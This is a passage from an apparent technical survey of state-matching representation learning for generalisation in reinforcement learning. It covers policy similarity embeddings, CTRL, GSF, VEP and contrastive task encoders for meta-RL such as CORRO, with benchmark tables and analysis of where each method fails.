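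PSEs probably help so much because jumps are so rare in the data. Imitation alone labels every state before the jump "right", whether the obstacle is 2 steps away or 30. PSM treats these states as different and matches each with the state in another level that is the same distance from the jump. The agent is therefore trained to judge its distance from the obstacle throughout the approach, not only in the 18 images labelled "jump".

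On the narrow grid, PSEs without augmentation solved 9.3% of the test levels, slightly fewer than dropout and a weight penalty did. With augmentation they solved 52.4%, but almost all of these were close to the training levels. Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to neural networks extrapolating poorly. The metric can provide correct pairs only for obstacle positions and floor heights that occur in training.

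The researchers chose the settings for every method by testing on 54 unseen levels from the wide grid. Those levels are among the 268 test levels, so the wide-grid scores may be somewhat too high for all methods. The researchers kept the same settings for the other two grids, where PSEs with augmentation also came first.

### Why both parts matter

Agarwal and colleagues separated the effects of the metric and the loss by changing one at a time, using random convolution and the wide grid throughout. The alternative metric was fixed-policy bisimulation, computed for the optimal policy, and the alternative loss was distance matching with a squared error, as in DBC.

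| Metric | Distance matching | Contrastive loss |
|---|---|---|
| Bisimulation | 41.4% | 23.1% |
| PSM | 17.5% | 87.0% |

Only PSM with the contrastive loss did better than random convolution by itself. The contrastive loss improved results with PSM and worsened them with bisimulation, which makes sense if the loss makes the encoder follow the metric more closely. In two-dimensional plots of the embeddings, the contrastive loss with bisimulation lined up states by their distance from the start, as the metric requires. With PSM, the loss lined up states by their distance from the obstacle.

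Distance matching did badly with PSM even though PSM was the right metric. In the plots, it aligned states across levels only at the moment of the jump. Agarwal and colleagues suggest that requiring exact distances is too restrictive, and the geometry of this task supports that. With $\gamma = 0.9$, states 0, 1 and 2 steps before a jump are at distances 1, 0.9 and 0.81 from any state after it. The distance between any two of these earlier states is the sum of their distances to the later state, which gives 1.9, 1.81 and 1.71. In Euclidean space, the later state would have to lie on the straight line between each pair of the three earlier states, which is impossible. Distance matching therefore can't reproduce all these distances exactly, while the contrastive loss only requires the right candidate to score highest. Roh and colleagues say more generally that the quality of generalisation depends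 on how well the target distance fits into the embedding space.

Arnold and Sha (2023), in *Policy-Induced Self-Supervision Improves Representation Finetuning in Visual RL*, give independent evidence from the jumping task that the arrangement of states matters. They trained an agent by RL on 70 levels, froze its encoder, and trained new heads on 70 others. A linear model could predict the optimal action from the frozen embeddings with 100% accuracy, and the distance to the obstacle to within about a pixel. Yet the agent with the frozen encoder did worse than one that learned a new encoder from scratch.

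When Arnold and Sha let the encoder keep learning, the agent did well. A state's five nearest neighbours then shared its optimal action 98.75% of the time, compared with 91.41% for the frozen encoder. The frozen embeddings held all the necessary information but placed too many states near others that needed a different action. This result supports the idea behind PSEs, although Arnold and Sha did not test them.

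### Red and green obstacles

Agarwal and colleagues also trained agents on a two-colour version of the task, in which the agent must jump over red obstacles and strike green ones. They used 18 levels of each colour, again on the wide grid. Every method solved nearly all the green test levels, where the agent only has to keep walking, but the methods' results differed on the red levels.

| Method | Red test levels solved |
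|---|---|
| Random convolution | 6.2% |
| Dropout and weight penalty | 19.5% |
| Random convolution + PSEs | 29.8% |
| PSEs | 37.9% |

Random convolution was the best single technique in the original task, but it was the worst in the task with red and green obstacles because it trains the encoder to ignore colour. The policy similarity metric (PSM) distinguishes red obstacles from green ones because the optimal actions differ at the moment of the jump.

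The distance $d^*$ suggests a way to check an augmentation $\psi$ before using it. If $d^*(x,\psi(x))$ is zero, the optimal behaviour is the same from the altered state as from the original. A mirror image fails this test in a game with "left" and "right" actions because the correct action changes too. The test requires the optimal policies for both the original and altered environments, so it is more useful for understanding augmentations than for choosing them in a new task.

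PSEs still failed on most red levels, possibly because the loss also compares red levels with green ones. A state $i$ steps before the jump in a red level is at the same distance, $\gamma^i$, from every state in a green level, so it has no good match there. The loss uses one of the green states as the positive anyway and pulls the two together.

### Spurious features in linear control

A simpler experiment tested whether PSM can remove misleading features from inputs that are not images. The task is a standard control problem with linear dynamics, in which the state consists of 20 numbers. The agent observes a fixed mixture of these numbers, scaled by 0.1, alongside 500 to 10,000 distractor features. The distractors are also mixtures of the 20 numbers, but each environment mixes them differently. An agent that relies on them can therefore choose perfect actions in training but fail in a new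 environment.

Agarwal and colleagues trained linear policies on two environments and tested them in new ones. They measured error as the difference in cost between each policy and an ideal controller that knows the true state. With PSM, the error was 0.02 or 0.03. The three other approaches used larger networks, sparse weights or a method for finding invariant policies. They all solved the training environments, but their errors in the new ones were between 24.8 and 32.6.

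This version of the method took pairs of observations with a PSM distance close to zero and trained the encoder to give both the same embedding. It did not use the contrastive loss. In this task, two observations have distance zero only if their 20 underlying numbers are the same. Such a pair differs only in its distractors, so the encoder has to cancel that difference to produce matching embeddings. It could still use whatever the two distractor mixtures have in common. Agarwal and colleagues conjecture that gradient descent drives the weights on the distractors to zero, and they found that it did so in practice.

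The near-perfect result depends on very strong information that the other approaches lacked. PSM effectively gave the learner pairs of observations that showed the same hidden state. The experiment shows that correct pairs can remove a spurious feature, but not how to find them.

### Video backgrounds

The last test used robot control from pixels. *The Distracting Control Suite* (Stone and colleagues, 2021) adds moving video backgrounds, camera motion and colour changes to DMControl. Agarwal and colleagues used only the video backgrounds, with two videos in training and 30 unseen ones at test time. They added the PSE loss to DrQ, the random-shift method, and trained for 500,000 steps with five seeds.

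No optimal policies were available for these tasks, so the researchers trained DrQ for 500,000 steps and treated the resulting policies as optimal. For a fair comparison, they also started the plain DrQ agent from those policies. PSEs still did better on all six tasks, raising the average score from 679 to 739.

In *Efficient Embedding of Semantic Similarity in Control Policies via Entangled Bisimulation* (2022), Bertran, Talbott and colleagues repeated the comparison on a harder version with a moving camera and two million steps. They also criticised sample-based estimates of the metric, because drawing the two next states independently can give a state a positive distance from itself, as in MICo. They corrected this with entangled sampling, which uses the same random numbers for both states, so that a state compared with itself has identical actions and next states, and a distance of zero.

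The first two columns of scores come from Agarwal and colleagues, and the other four come from Bertran and colleagues. The last two columns use the corrected estimate, one with actions and the other with rewards.

| Task | DrQ | DrQ + PSEs | DrQ, moving camera | DrQ + PSEs, moving camera | Corrected, actions | Corrected, rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in cup | 748 | 805 | 311 | 563 | 683 | 735 |
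| Cartpole | 689 | 753 | 229 | 248 | 280 | 270 |
| Cheetah | 219 | 282 | 145 | 161 | 175 | 146 |
| Finger | 764 | 803 | 293 | 348 | 354 | 487 |
| Reacher | 943 | 962 | 613 | 680 | 666 | 574 |
| Walker | 709 | 829 | 142 | 379 | 364 | 472 |

The independent test by Bertran and colleagues confirms that PSM can improve on DrQ, raising the average score from 289 to 397, although most of the gain came from ball-in-cup and walker. They describe the methods they compare as fitting distances with a squared loss, so their results are more informative about the metric than about the contrastive procedure. The absolute scores are harder to reproduce. Without camera motion, their PSE agent averaged 502 after two million steps, compared with 734 in the original paper for an agent trained from scratch for 500,000 steps.

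After the correction, comparing rewards worked about as well as comparing actions, with averages of 447 and 420. Comparing rewards didn't do the harm here that bisimulation did in the jumping task, because the environments in the video test differ only in their backgrounds. The robot, the rewards and the best actions are the same in all of them, so a good match by reward is usually a good match by action too. The choice matters when corresponding states earn different rewards, or when states with the same rewards need different actions.

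The video test is an easy one for matching states across environments because a sequence of actions works equally well in front of any background. Agarwal and colleagues relied on this when they computed PSM from such sequences. Many of the resulting pairs probably show nearly the same movement in front of two videos. Two training videos is very few, and adding more might achieve some of the same effect without a metric. In *The Distracting Control Suite*, scores on unseen videos rose with the number of training videos before levelling off.

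*Learning Generalizable Representations for Reinforcement Learning via Adaptive Meta-learner of Behavioral Similarities* (2022) introduced AMBS, which beat the published PSE results on all six tasks, with an average of 815 against 734. The AMBS developers copied the PSE scores from the original paper, so differences in set-up may account for part of the gap. The large 2025 comparison by Luo and colleagues tested only reward-based metrics, so it leaves open whether PSM would add anything to self-prediction and normalisation, which explained most of the success of the methods they tested.

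### The need for good policies

PSEs need a good policy for every training environment before the encoder can learn from the metric. Agarwal and colleagues tested how good these policies have to be by computing PSM from policies that take the wrong action with probability $\epsilon$. On the wide grid, PSEs worked nearly as well up to $\epsilon = 0.4$ as they did without these errors, and got worse only at 0.5, where the policy is random.

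A game with two actions shows why. When jumping is optimal in one state but not the other, the immediate difference between the policies is $1-2\epsilon$. When the same action is optimal in both states, the difference is zero. At $\epsilon = 0.4$ the metric distinguishes the two cases, because the first difference is 0.2, but at $\epsilon = 0.5$ the difference is zero for every pair of states. Agarwal and colleagues also proved that the error in the distance between two states is at most the sum of the long-term differences between the flawed and optimal policies from each state.

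The experiment tests the method under easier conditions than real training would. The errors were random and equally likely everywhere, and the agent still imitated the optimal actions. A partly trained policy is more likely to make the same mistake every time in a difficult situation, and PSM would then match states by that mistake.

Even optimal policies can produce misleading distances if several actions are equally good. Suppose an agent can pass a pillar on either side. If its policy is to go left in one level and right in another, PSM separates two states that could share the same behaviour. Agarwal and colleagues assume that each environment has a single optimal policy, which is true of the jumping task but not of many larger ones.

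The paper's calculation of the metric also relies on deterministic environments, where each action leads to one known next state and the Wasserstein term reduces to a single distance. The paper leaves good approximations for environments with random transitions to future work. The strongest results thus come from a deterministic game with two actions and 286 levels, in which the distance to the obstacle alone determines what to do.

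Several later methods replace the optimal policy with something easier to obtain. The corrected metric of Bertran and colleagues uses the agent's current policy and a learned model of the environment. PiSCO, by Arnold and Sha, also uses the current policy. It makes two altered copies of an observation and trains the encoder so that the policy gives both copies similar action probabilities. When Arnold and Sha moved agents from one DMControl task to another, such as from walking to running, PiSCO worked better than making the embeddings themselves similar, and CURL's loss brought no benefit. But both copies show the same moment, so PiSCO, like CURL, never directly compares states from different levels.

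Liang, Chen and Liu (2023) argue in *Sequential Action-Induced Invariant Representation for Reinforcement Learning* that PSM compares actions one step at a time, which gives too little information. The criticism is only partly fair, since PSM's second term already includes later actions. Their method, SAR, trains the encoder to predict the distribution of a whole sequence of actions, which it recomputes with the agent's latest policy. SAR doesn't need to model transitions or compute distances between pairs of states, and it did better than recent competing methods on DMControl with unseen distractions. It assumes that the background moves independently of the robot, because otherwise the actions would help to predict the background too.

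*Learning Action-based Representations Using Invariance* (2024) defines a bisimulation-like distance based on what the agent can control, without using the reward or the policy. Two states are close if the agent's actions have similar effects in both, now and later, averaged over random actions. An agent can learn this distance before it has a task, but the distance then cannot reflect which action is best. It may therefore treat a red and a green obstacle as alike if they respond to the agent in the same way.

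These substitutes lose some of what made PSM useful in the jumping task, where the known best actions in each training level determined exactly which states corresponded. In a large family of games, finding those actions means solving every training level first. Later methods such as CTRL avoid this by matching states without expert policies.

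## Matching states across environments without expert policies

An agent that is still learning has no optimal actions to compare, but it does have observations, actions and rewards from every training level. Three methods use this experience to decide which states in different levels correspond. Cross-Trajectory Representation Learning (CTRL) matches states by similar stretches of play, Generalized Similarity Functions (GSF) by similar predictions about the future, and Value Explicit Pretraining (VEP) by similar returns. Each criterion is a substitute for optimal behaviour, and they fail in different situations.

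### CTRL and neighbouring clusters

*Cross-Trajectory Representation Learning for Zero-Shot Generalization in RL* (2021) introduced CTRL as an addition to PPO, a standard RL algorithm that improves a policy through many small changes to its action probabilities. While PPO plays the training levels, CTRL trains the encoder in four steps:

1. It cuts short pieces out of the agent's recent trajectories and turns each piece into a single vector.
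2. It sorts the vectors into clusters by comparing them with a set of learned cluster centres. The sorting happens online, so the centres move as the encoder changes and new experience arrives. It also spreads the pieces evenly, because otherwise the encoder could send everything to one cluster.
3. For each cluster it finds the nearest other clusters, then draws one piece from the cluster and one from a neighbour.
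4. A small network tries to predict the second piece's vector from the first's, and the encoder changes to make the prediction easier.

The two pieces can come from different levels, so the fourth step can pull together the representations of a ledge in level 3 and a ledge in level 40 without anyone having solved either level. The pieces come from neighbouring clusters because the encoder already places members of one cluster close together and would learn little from matching them. Spreading pieces evenly across clusters can also separate similar ones, and prediction between neighbours can draw them together again. For example, if 30% of all pieces show the agent running over flat ground and there are 100 clusters of equal size, those pieces have to fill about 30 clusters.

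CTRL is only loosely contrastive because its prediction step pulls vectors together without using explicit negatives. The clustering keeps the embeddings apart by assigning each piece to some clusters rather than others.

PPO's policy and value heads learn from reward, but no reward gradient reaches the encoder. CTRL's developers argue that reward can make an encoder overfit to its training levels, and they compare CTRL's effect to that of a reward-free bisimulation metric. The comparison is loose, because a bisimulation metric gives each pair of states a distance that doesn't depend on any encoder, whereas CTRL treats two pieces of trajectory as neighbours if the current encoder places them near each other.

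Adding CTRL to PPO improved zero-shot generalisation on Procgen. CTRL's developers also tested policy similarity embeddings (PSEs) on Procgen, computing the distances from random policies in one version and from pretrained policies in another. The random version is a weak test because PSEs need policies that are better than random. The pretrained version is a stronger test, but pretraining requires experience beyond what CTRL uses.

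### GSF and ranked predictions

Mazoure, Kostrikov and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Zero-shot Generalization in Offline Reinforcement Learning using Generalized Similarity Functions*, took the problem to offline RL, where the agent learns from a fixed dataset and can't collect more. (Mazoure had also led the work on CTRL.)

The opening example is two levels of Climber, a Procgen game, that have nearly the same underlying state. Their values are also nearly the same, with a normalised mean squared error of 0.04. Yet the same PPO policy acts quite differently in them, with an average total variation distance of 0.44 between its action probabilities. A method that compares actions would therefore treat these levels as different. The reverse is true in the jumping task, since rewards there give little information about when to jump.

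Mazoure and colleagues point out that a level can have several optimal policies but only one optimal value function. This is a good reason to compare optimal values, but GSF estimates the values of the policy that gathered the data. If that policy performs badly in only one of two matching levels, its values will differ between them.

The method starts from a signal $c(o,a)$, called a cumulant, and learns to predict its discounted future sum in each level $i$:

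$$G_i(o_t) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k\ge 0}\gamma^k\,c(o_{t+k},a_{t+k})\Big].$$

If the cumulant is the reward, $G_i$ is the ordinary value. If it is 1 whenever the agent jumps and 0 otherwise, $G_i$ is a discounted count of future jumps. With a third choice of cumulant, $G_i$ predicts which observations the agent will visit.

Predictions from different levels may be on different scales, so GSF compares their ranks rather than their values. It sorts the observations of each level by $G_i$ and divides them into $K$ groups of equal size, with $K = 7$ in the Procgen experiments. If values are spread evenly from 0 to 10 in one level and from 0 to 1 in another, observations with values of 9.5 in the first and 0.95 in the second both fall in the top group and get the same label.

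The encoder then learns to predict the label $l(o)$ from the embedding $z$:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{e^{w_{l(o)}\cdot h(z)/\tau}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{w_k\cdot h(z)/\tau}}\right].$$

Here $h$ is a small network, $w_k$ is a learned vector for group $k$, and $\tau$ is a constant that controls how much differences between scores matter. The loss is InfoNCE with the same seven candidates for every anchor. The vector of the observation's own group is the positive and the other six are negatives, so observations with the same label move towards the same vector whatever level they come from. A version that compared pairs of observations directly was less stable. The encoder also learns from conservative Q-learning (CQL), an offline form of Q-learning that lowers the values of actions the dataset rarely contains.

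Using too few groups puts unrelated observations together, while too many make the labels depend on chance variation in the sample. Mazoure and colleagues proved a bound on how far apart two values with the same label can be, but it assumes that the two levels' signals nearly agree at every step. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the signals may differ by only about 1% of the permitted error. If a reward of 1 arrives at step 5 in one level and step 10 in the other, this condition fails unless the permitted error is about 99, even though no value can exceed 100. The bound is therefore little help with mismatched levels, which are the reason GSF uses ranks.

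The labels may also be noisier than the method's description suggests. The algorithm in the 2021 version of the GSF paper estimates the ranks from each training batch. A batch of 1,024 observations from 200 levels has about five per level, fewer than the number of groups.

### The offline Procgen results

To test generalisation from fixed data, Mazoure and colleagues built an offline version of Procgen with 5 million transitions from 200 levels of each of 16 games. They trained a PPO agent on those levels for 25 million steps in each game, then recorded its play with at most 10% random actions. They trained every method for a million steps, using five seeds and random crops, and tested it on the full range of "easy" levels.

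The table summarises the per-game averages in the 2021 version, each measured against plain CQL. Behavioural cloning copies the recorded actions. Cross-State Self-Constraint (CSSC) treats observations as alike if the same sequence of actions follows them.

| Method | Basis for likeness | Games above CQL (of 16) | Median difference from CQL |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSF | Rank of predicted return | 11 | +12% |
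| Behavioural cloning | None | 6 | −5% |
| PSEs | Policy's actions, now and later | 7 | −13% |
| CSSC | Identical action sequences | 2 | −63% |
| DeepMDP | Rewards and next embeddings | 1 | −66% |

GSF beat PSEs in 12 of the 16 games and did better overall than CURL and CTRL. Its mean gain over CQL was 26%, but 15% without Climber, the game that motivated the method. GSF scored nearly three times as much as CQL in that game. The median gain was 12%, which is useful but modest. GSF may also have had some advantage in tuning, because its developers compared several combinations of group number, temperature and network for it but used one tuned setting for each of the other methods.

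Adding CSSC or DeepMDP made the agent perform much worse. CSSC's drop probably comes from the recorded policy, PPO, whose action choices on Procgen stay quite random even after training. Two runs from the same situation therefore soon produce different action sequences.

The best cumulant depended on the benchmark. On offline Procgen, rewards and future observations worked about equally well, and action counts gave more variable results. Action counts did better than rewards on four robot tasks with video backgrounds, tested on ten unseen backgrounds with three seeds. The choice can matter so much because different cumulants can order the same states differently. In the jumping task, an optimal agent $i$ steps before its only jump has a discounted jump count of $\gamma^i$, so ranking by that count orders these states by their distance from the jump, as the policy similarity metric (PSM) does,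 whereas ranking by reward orders them by horizontal position. Mazoure and colleagues acknowledge that searching for a good cumulant and group number can take a lot of computation.

GSF doesn't depend on a fixed dataset. In ordinary online Procgen, with 200 training levels and 20 million frames, PPO with GSF matched or beat both plain PPO and PPO with PSEs in most games.

Later results raise doubts about CQL as a baseline. Mediratta, You and colleagues (2024), in *The Generalization Gap in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, collected new Procgen datasets and found that, on new levels, behavioural cloning clearly beat CQL and the other offline methods they tested. This held even when half the data came from an agent at 50% of expert performance. In Mazoure and colleagues' results, cloning was slightly behind CQL. The two studies used different datasets and implementations, so neither result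 refutes the other, but a 12% gain over CQL is less impressive if cloning can beat CQL by more. Mediratta and colleagues did not test GSF.

They also increased the number of training levels from 200 to 100,000 while keeping the dataset at a million transitions, and scores on new levels rose substantially. Ten times as much data from the same 200 levels helped only slightly. Matching states across levels is a way to get more from a limited set of levels, but where more levels are easy to generate, generating them may be simpler.

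### VEP and similar returns

*Value Explicit Pretraining for Learning Transferable Representations* (Lekkala, Bao and colleagues, 2026) matches states from different tasks, such as two shooting games with different graphics, provided the tasks have similar objectives. Its method, VEP, learns from recordings of play that contain images and occasional rewards but no actions. A 2023 version of the paper assumed that every recording showed an expert succeeding, while the published method accepts recordings of players who often fail.

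VEP labels each frame with the discounted return that actually followed. In the Atari experiments the sum stops at the next reward, which counts as 1, so a frame $n$ steps before a reward gets the label $\gamma^n$. VEP discards frames that no reward follows. It then picks an anchor, a positive whose label is within a threshold of the anchor's, and a negative whose label is further away. All three can come from different tasks. The loss is

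$$\max\big(0,\ \|z_a-z_p\|^2-\|z_a-z_n\|^2+\epsilon\big),$$

where $z_a$, $z_p$ and $z_n$ are the three embeddings. If the squared distances are 0.5 to the positive and 0.6 to the negative, and the margin $\epsilon$ is 0.2, the loss is 0.1. Once the negative is further than the positive by the full margin, the loss is zero and training leaves that triplet alone.

The threshold makes matching less strict the farther a frame is from a reward. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and a threshold of 0.03, the best value in the experiments, a frame that earns a reward matches only frames within 3 steps of a reward. A frame 100 steps away matches frames 93 to 108 steps away, and a frame 300 steps away matches frames 253 to 394 steps away.

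Lekkala and colleagues pretrained an encoder on two tasks in each of three domains, then trained a new policy on top of it with PPO. They froze the encoder in the Atari and navigation tests. Because a new policy is trained each time, the results measure sample efficiency, not zero-shot generalisation, as in ATC's transfer tests.

On Atari, the pretraining games were Demon Attack and Space Invaders. VEP did nearly 25% better than competing pretraining methods on these two, and its lead was larger on unseen shooting games, with almost twice the reward on Phoenix. The competitors included one that takes future states as positives, as contrastive goal-reaching does, and one that matches frames close together in time. In the second domain, agents navigated street photographs of a new area towards a goal at a fixed displacement from the start. VEP beat the same competitors there and was 2.1 times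 faster in reaching the performance of an agent trained from scratch. Every agent also received its position relative to the start, which makes the task easier but doesn't favour VEP.

The most informative comparison comes from the third domain, an ant robot in visual mazes, where Lekkala and colleagues trained another encoder to predict the return labels directly. It had the same information as VEP but did worse on the unseen mazes, so the benefit came from how VEP uses the labels to arrange states, not from the labels alone. Plots of the embeddings support this. VEP mixed the two training mazes, while the method that matches frames close in time put them in separate clusters, much as ordinary temporal contrast did in Sokoban.

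VEP compares raw returns rather than ranking them as GSF does. Lekkala and colleagues suspect that VEP did better in navigation than on Atari because returns were distributed more similarly across cities than across games. Ranking the returns would remove some of the difference in distributions, but Lekkala and colleagues did not test this.

### Wrong mergers and wrong separations

A simple pair of states shows where each stand-in goes wrong.

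In the two-colour jumping game, an agent walking towards a red obstacle and one walking towards a green obstacle produce almost the same short piece of play if it ends before the obstacle. CTRL may well merge the two, although the agent has to jump in only one of them. Like PSM in the pillar example, CTRL may also separate two matching rooms because the agent climbed the left of two equally good ladders in one room and the right in the other.

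GSF's ranks can mislead when levels differ in difficulty. If the recorded agent often reaches a coin in one level but never gets closer than 50 steps in another, GSF gives the same top-group label to states one step from the coin in the first level and states 50 steps away in the second. It can also give identical situations different labels. A state that ranks above 40% of its own level's observations goes in the third of seven groups, but the same state in a poorer level, where it ranks above 80%, goes in the sixth.

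Such errors can also occur when the cumulant is future observations. The prediction is then a vector, and GSF ranks observations only by that vector's length. The 2021 version relates the length to how often the data-gathering policy visited the observation, so two unrelated places that the policy visited equally often can get the same label.

VEP merges states that are equally far from a reward, wherever the reward lies. In Space Invaders, a state where an alien on the left will be hit in ten steps has the same label as one where an alien on the right will be hit in ten steps, but the ship has to move in opposite directions. An encoder trained on this loss alone could discard which side the alien is on. VEP can also push apart two copies of the same state if they come from players of different skill. If a good player scores 20 steps later and a poor one 120 steps later, the labels at $\gamma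 = 0.99$ are 0.82 and 0.30, and one copy can serve as a negative for the other.

GSF's encoder has some protection against merging states that need different actions, because it is also trained with CQL's loss, and lowering that loss requires telling the actions apart. A frozen VEP encoder lacks this protection because later training doesn't update it.

### Judging likeness by a policy that is still learning

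CTRL also has a circular dependency. It uses the agent's trajectories to determine which states are alike, but those trajectories depend on the policy, and the policy acts on embeddings that CTRL has trained. At the start of training the agent behaves almost at random, so similar behavior in two states isn't evidence that they require the same skill.

According to the CTRL paper, the grouping improves along with the policy. A slightly better agent produces trajectories that reflect the task a little more, which give better clusters, and the resulting better encoder helps the agent improve again. This is plausible, and the Procgen results suggest that the process often goes well, but the same loop can also preserve a mistake.

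Suppose the encoder has merged the approaches to red and green obstacles. The policy must then jump with the same probability $p$ in both cases. If the two colours are equally common and success in each level depends only on this decision, the agent succeeds in a fraction $p$ of the red levels and $1-p$ of the green ones, which is half of all levels whatever $p$ is. Training the policy for longer can't help, and the reward can't correct the encoder directly because the reward gradient stops at the heads. Pieces of trajectory that end before the obstacle still look alike, but pieces that include the result can differ, because walking into a red obstacle ends the game and walking into a green one doesn't. CTRL can learn the difference if its pieces run past the decision and the agent still tries both actions.

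Offline GSF and VEP avoid the loop because their data don't change, but any flaws in the recorded play stay in the labels. VEP seems fairly robust to these flaws. In the navigation task, Lekkala and colleagues found that results changed little when they pretrained on episodes of different lengths or on recordings that covered only 10% of the route. But the task gives rewards at milestones, so even a poor player is probably never far from the next one, and a game with a single reward at the end would be a harder test.

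The online version of GSF updates its predictions while the agent trains, so old errors fade as the policy improves. But the labels also change, so the encoder has to keep relearning which states to group together.

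## Embedding whole tasks in meta-reinforcement learning

CTRL, GSF and VEP are methods for learning which moments of play are alike. The same question arises for whole tasks in meta-reinforcement learning (meta-RL), which trains one agent on many related tasks so that it can learn a new one from a little experience. The agent often can't identify the task from states alone. For example, a simulated cheetah gets the same kind of joint readings whether it should run at speed 1 or speed 3, and only the rewards differ. The agent therefore first collects some transitions, each consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state. A task encoder turns these into a task embedding $z$, and the policy $\pi(a|s,z)$ chooses actions based on the state and the embedding.

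If two tasks get the same embedding, the agent acts the same way in every state they share. A contrastive loss on tasks therefore determines how the agent treats many states at once. The task is a context variable, like the walls of a maze, but it is hidden from the agent. In the maze example, taking negatives from the anchor's own maze discouraged the encoder from recording the walls. A task encoder has to record the context, so its negatives usually come from other tasks.

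### Same task, different task

*Towards Effective Context for Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Fu, Tang and colleagues, 2020) sets out the basic scheme in a method called CCM. Each training step picks one of $M$ training tasks and draws two separate batches of transitions from that task's replay buffer, one as the anchor and one as the positive. A batch from each of the other $M-1$ tasks serves as a negative, and the loss is InfoNCE. CCM doesn't need to crop or otherwise alter the data, because two random batches from the same task already differ in most respects other than the task.

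The labels are crude, because a task with a target speed of 1.1 counts as a negative for one with a target speed of 1, just as a task with a target speed of 3 does. The loss gives the encoder no incentive to place 1.1 nearer to 1, although doing so would help an agent given a new target of 1.05. Similar tasks end up close together mainly because they produce similar transitions, which are hard for a network to distinguish.

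Fu and colleagues trained encoders from the value function or from predicting transitions, with and without an added contrastive loss. The encoders with the contrastive loss did as well or better. In two tests, the new tasks lay outside the training range, for example target speeds of 2.5 to 3 after training on speeds up to 2.5, and combining the contrastive and value losses worked best. These tests are a little easier than strict zero-shot generalisation because the agent gets some experience of the new task first, although its weights stay fixed.

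An encoder can't identify a task from transitions that would look the same in every task. Fu and colleagues therefore trained a second agent to gather the transitions, and rewarded it for each transition that made the current task easier to distinguish from the others. On three tasks with sparse rewards, the encoder with this exploring agent outperformed the same encoder without it.

### When the encoder recognises the policy

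In CCM the agent gathers its own data. Offline meta-RL instead starts from fixed recordings, usually made by a different policy for each task. FOCAL, a method by Li, Yang and Luo, trains a task encoder on such recordings. Yuan and Lu (2022), in *Robust Task Representations for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning via Contrastive Learning*, give its loss for two trajectories with embeddings $q_i$ and $q_j$ as

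$$\mathcal{L} = \begin{cases}\|q_i-q_j\|^2 & \text{same task}\\[4pt] \dfrac{\beta}{\|q_i-q_j\|^n+\epsilon} & \text{different tasks.}\end{cases}$$

The first line pulls trajectories from the same task together. The second pushes different tasks apart, strongly when they are close and hardly at all when far apart.

The trouble is that "same task" also means "same recording policy". If policy $\pi_i$ recorded task $i$, the probability of a trajectory $\tau$ is

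$$p_i(\tau) = p(s_0)\prod_t \pi_i(a_t|s_t)\,p_i(r_t,s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t),$$

and the evidence for task $i$ over task $j$ splits into two sums:

$$\log\frac{p_i(\tau)}{p_j(\tau)} = \sum_t\log\frac{\pi_i(a_t|s_t)}{\pi_j(a_t|s_t)} + \sum_t\log\frac{p_i(r_t,s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}{p_j(r_t,s_{t+1}|s_t,a_t)}.$$

Only the second sum concerns the task. The loss rewards an encoder equally for using either.

Suppose the goal is on the left in one task and on the right in another, and each recorded policy steps towards its own goal 90% of the time. One step to the left makes the first task nine times as likely as the second, and two steps make it 81 times as likely. The encoder can therefore sort the recordings by task almost perfectly without using the rewards. If the agent explores to the right in a new episode where the goal is on the left, the encoder identifies the wrong task, and the policy keeps moving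 the agent away from the goal.

This mismatch is hard to avoid. Nakhaeinezhadfard, Scannell and Pajarinen (2024) point out in *Entropy Regularized Task Representation Learning for Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* that an agent in a new task has to explore with a random policy, with its own policy and a provisional embedding, or with a mixture of the two. None of these necessarily behaves like the policies that produced the recordings.

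### Holding the state and action fixed

The encoder in Yuan and Lu's method, CORRO, embeds single transitions instead of trajectories, and a second network combines the embeddings in a weighted sum. CORRO also changes the negatives. For an anchor $(s,a,r,s')$, the positive is another transition from the same task. Each negative keeps the anchor's $s$ and $a$ but has the reward and next state that another task would have produced.

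Consider an encoder that reads only the state and action, which are all that a policy can leave its mark on. Every negative then gets exactly the anchor's embedding. CORRO scores pairs by the cosine of the angle between embeddings, so each negative gets the highest possible score, 1, and the positive's score $c$ can at best equal it. With 16 negatives, the probability of the positive is

$$\frac{e^{c}}{e^{c}+16\,e^{1}} \le \frac{1}{17}.$$

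Without using the reward and next state, the encoder does no better than guessing, and its loss cannot fall below $\ln 17 = 2.83$. It does worse than guessing if it gives the positive a different embedding because the state or action differs, so traces of the policy raise the loss. The encoder may still use the state and action to interpret the reward and next state. In a navigation task where the reward is minus the distance to the goal, for instance, a reward of $-1$ places the goal on a circle around the present position, and the encoder needs that position to locate the circle.

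Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Scrutinize What We Ignore*, restate the difference in terms of information, using an earlier result. Write $X_b$ for the states and actions in the data $X$, and $X_t$ for the rewards and next states. By the chain rule,

$$I(Z;X) = I(Z;X_b) + I(Z;X_t\,|\,X_b).$$

FOCAL's loss raises the whole sum, including what the embedding records about behaviour, while CORRO's raises only the last term.

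Offline datasets don't show what reward and next state another task would have produced from the same state and action, so CORRO generates its negative examples. One version trains a generative model on data from all the tasks, then samples a plausible reward and next state from the model. The other adds random noise to the anchor's reward, which makes sense only when the tasks differ in reward alone.

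### Tests with unfamiliar policies

Yuan and Lu recorded data from 20 training tasks in each of five environments and tested on 20 new ones. In the easy test, the agent received a trajectory from a policy trained on the new task, as in the training data. In the hard test, the trajectory came from a policy saved at some point during training on an arbitrary task. The table gives average returns over five seeds, where higher is better. Offline PEARL trains its encoder on the RL loss alone.

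| Environment | FOCAL, familiar | FOCAL, unfamiliar | PEARL, familiar | PEARL, unfamiliar | CORRO, familiar | CORRO, unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Point robot (goal) | −6.1 | −7.3 | −5.4 | −6.7 | −5.2 | −6.4 |
| Ant (direction) | 110 | 54 | 155 | 142 | 157 | 155 |
| Cheetah (speed) | −38 | −204 | −31 | −243 | −34 | −90 |
| Walker (body, friction) | 225 | 193 | 259 | 255 | 302 | 284 |
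| Hopper (body, friction) | 196 | 200 | 244 | 237 | 268 | 268 |

The failure is clearest with the cheetah. FOCAL performed adequately on familiar data but far worse on unfamiliar data. CORRO lost much less, though its return still fell from −34 to −90. An encoder that learned from the true target speeds scored −32 in both tests, so the drop comes from CORRO's embedding rather than a limit in the data.

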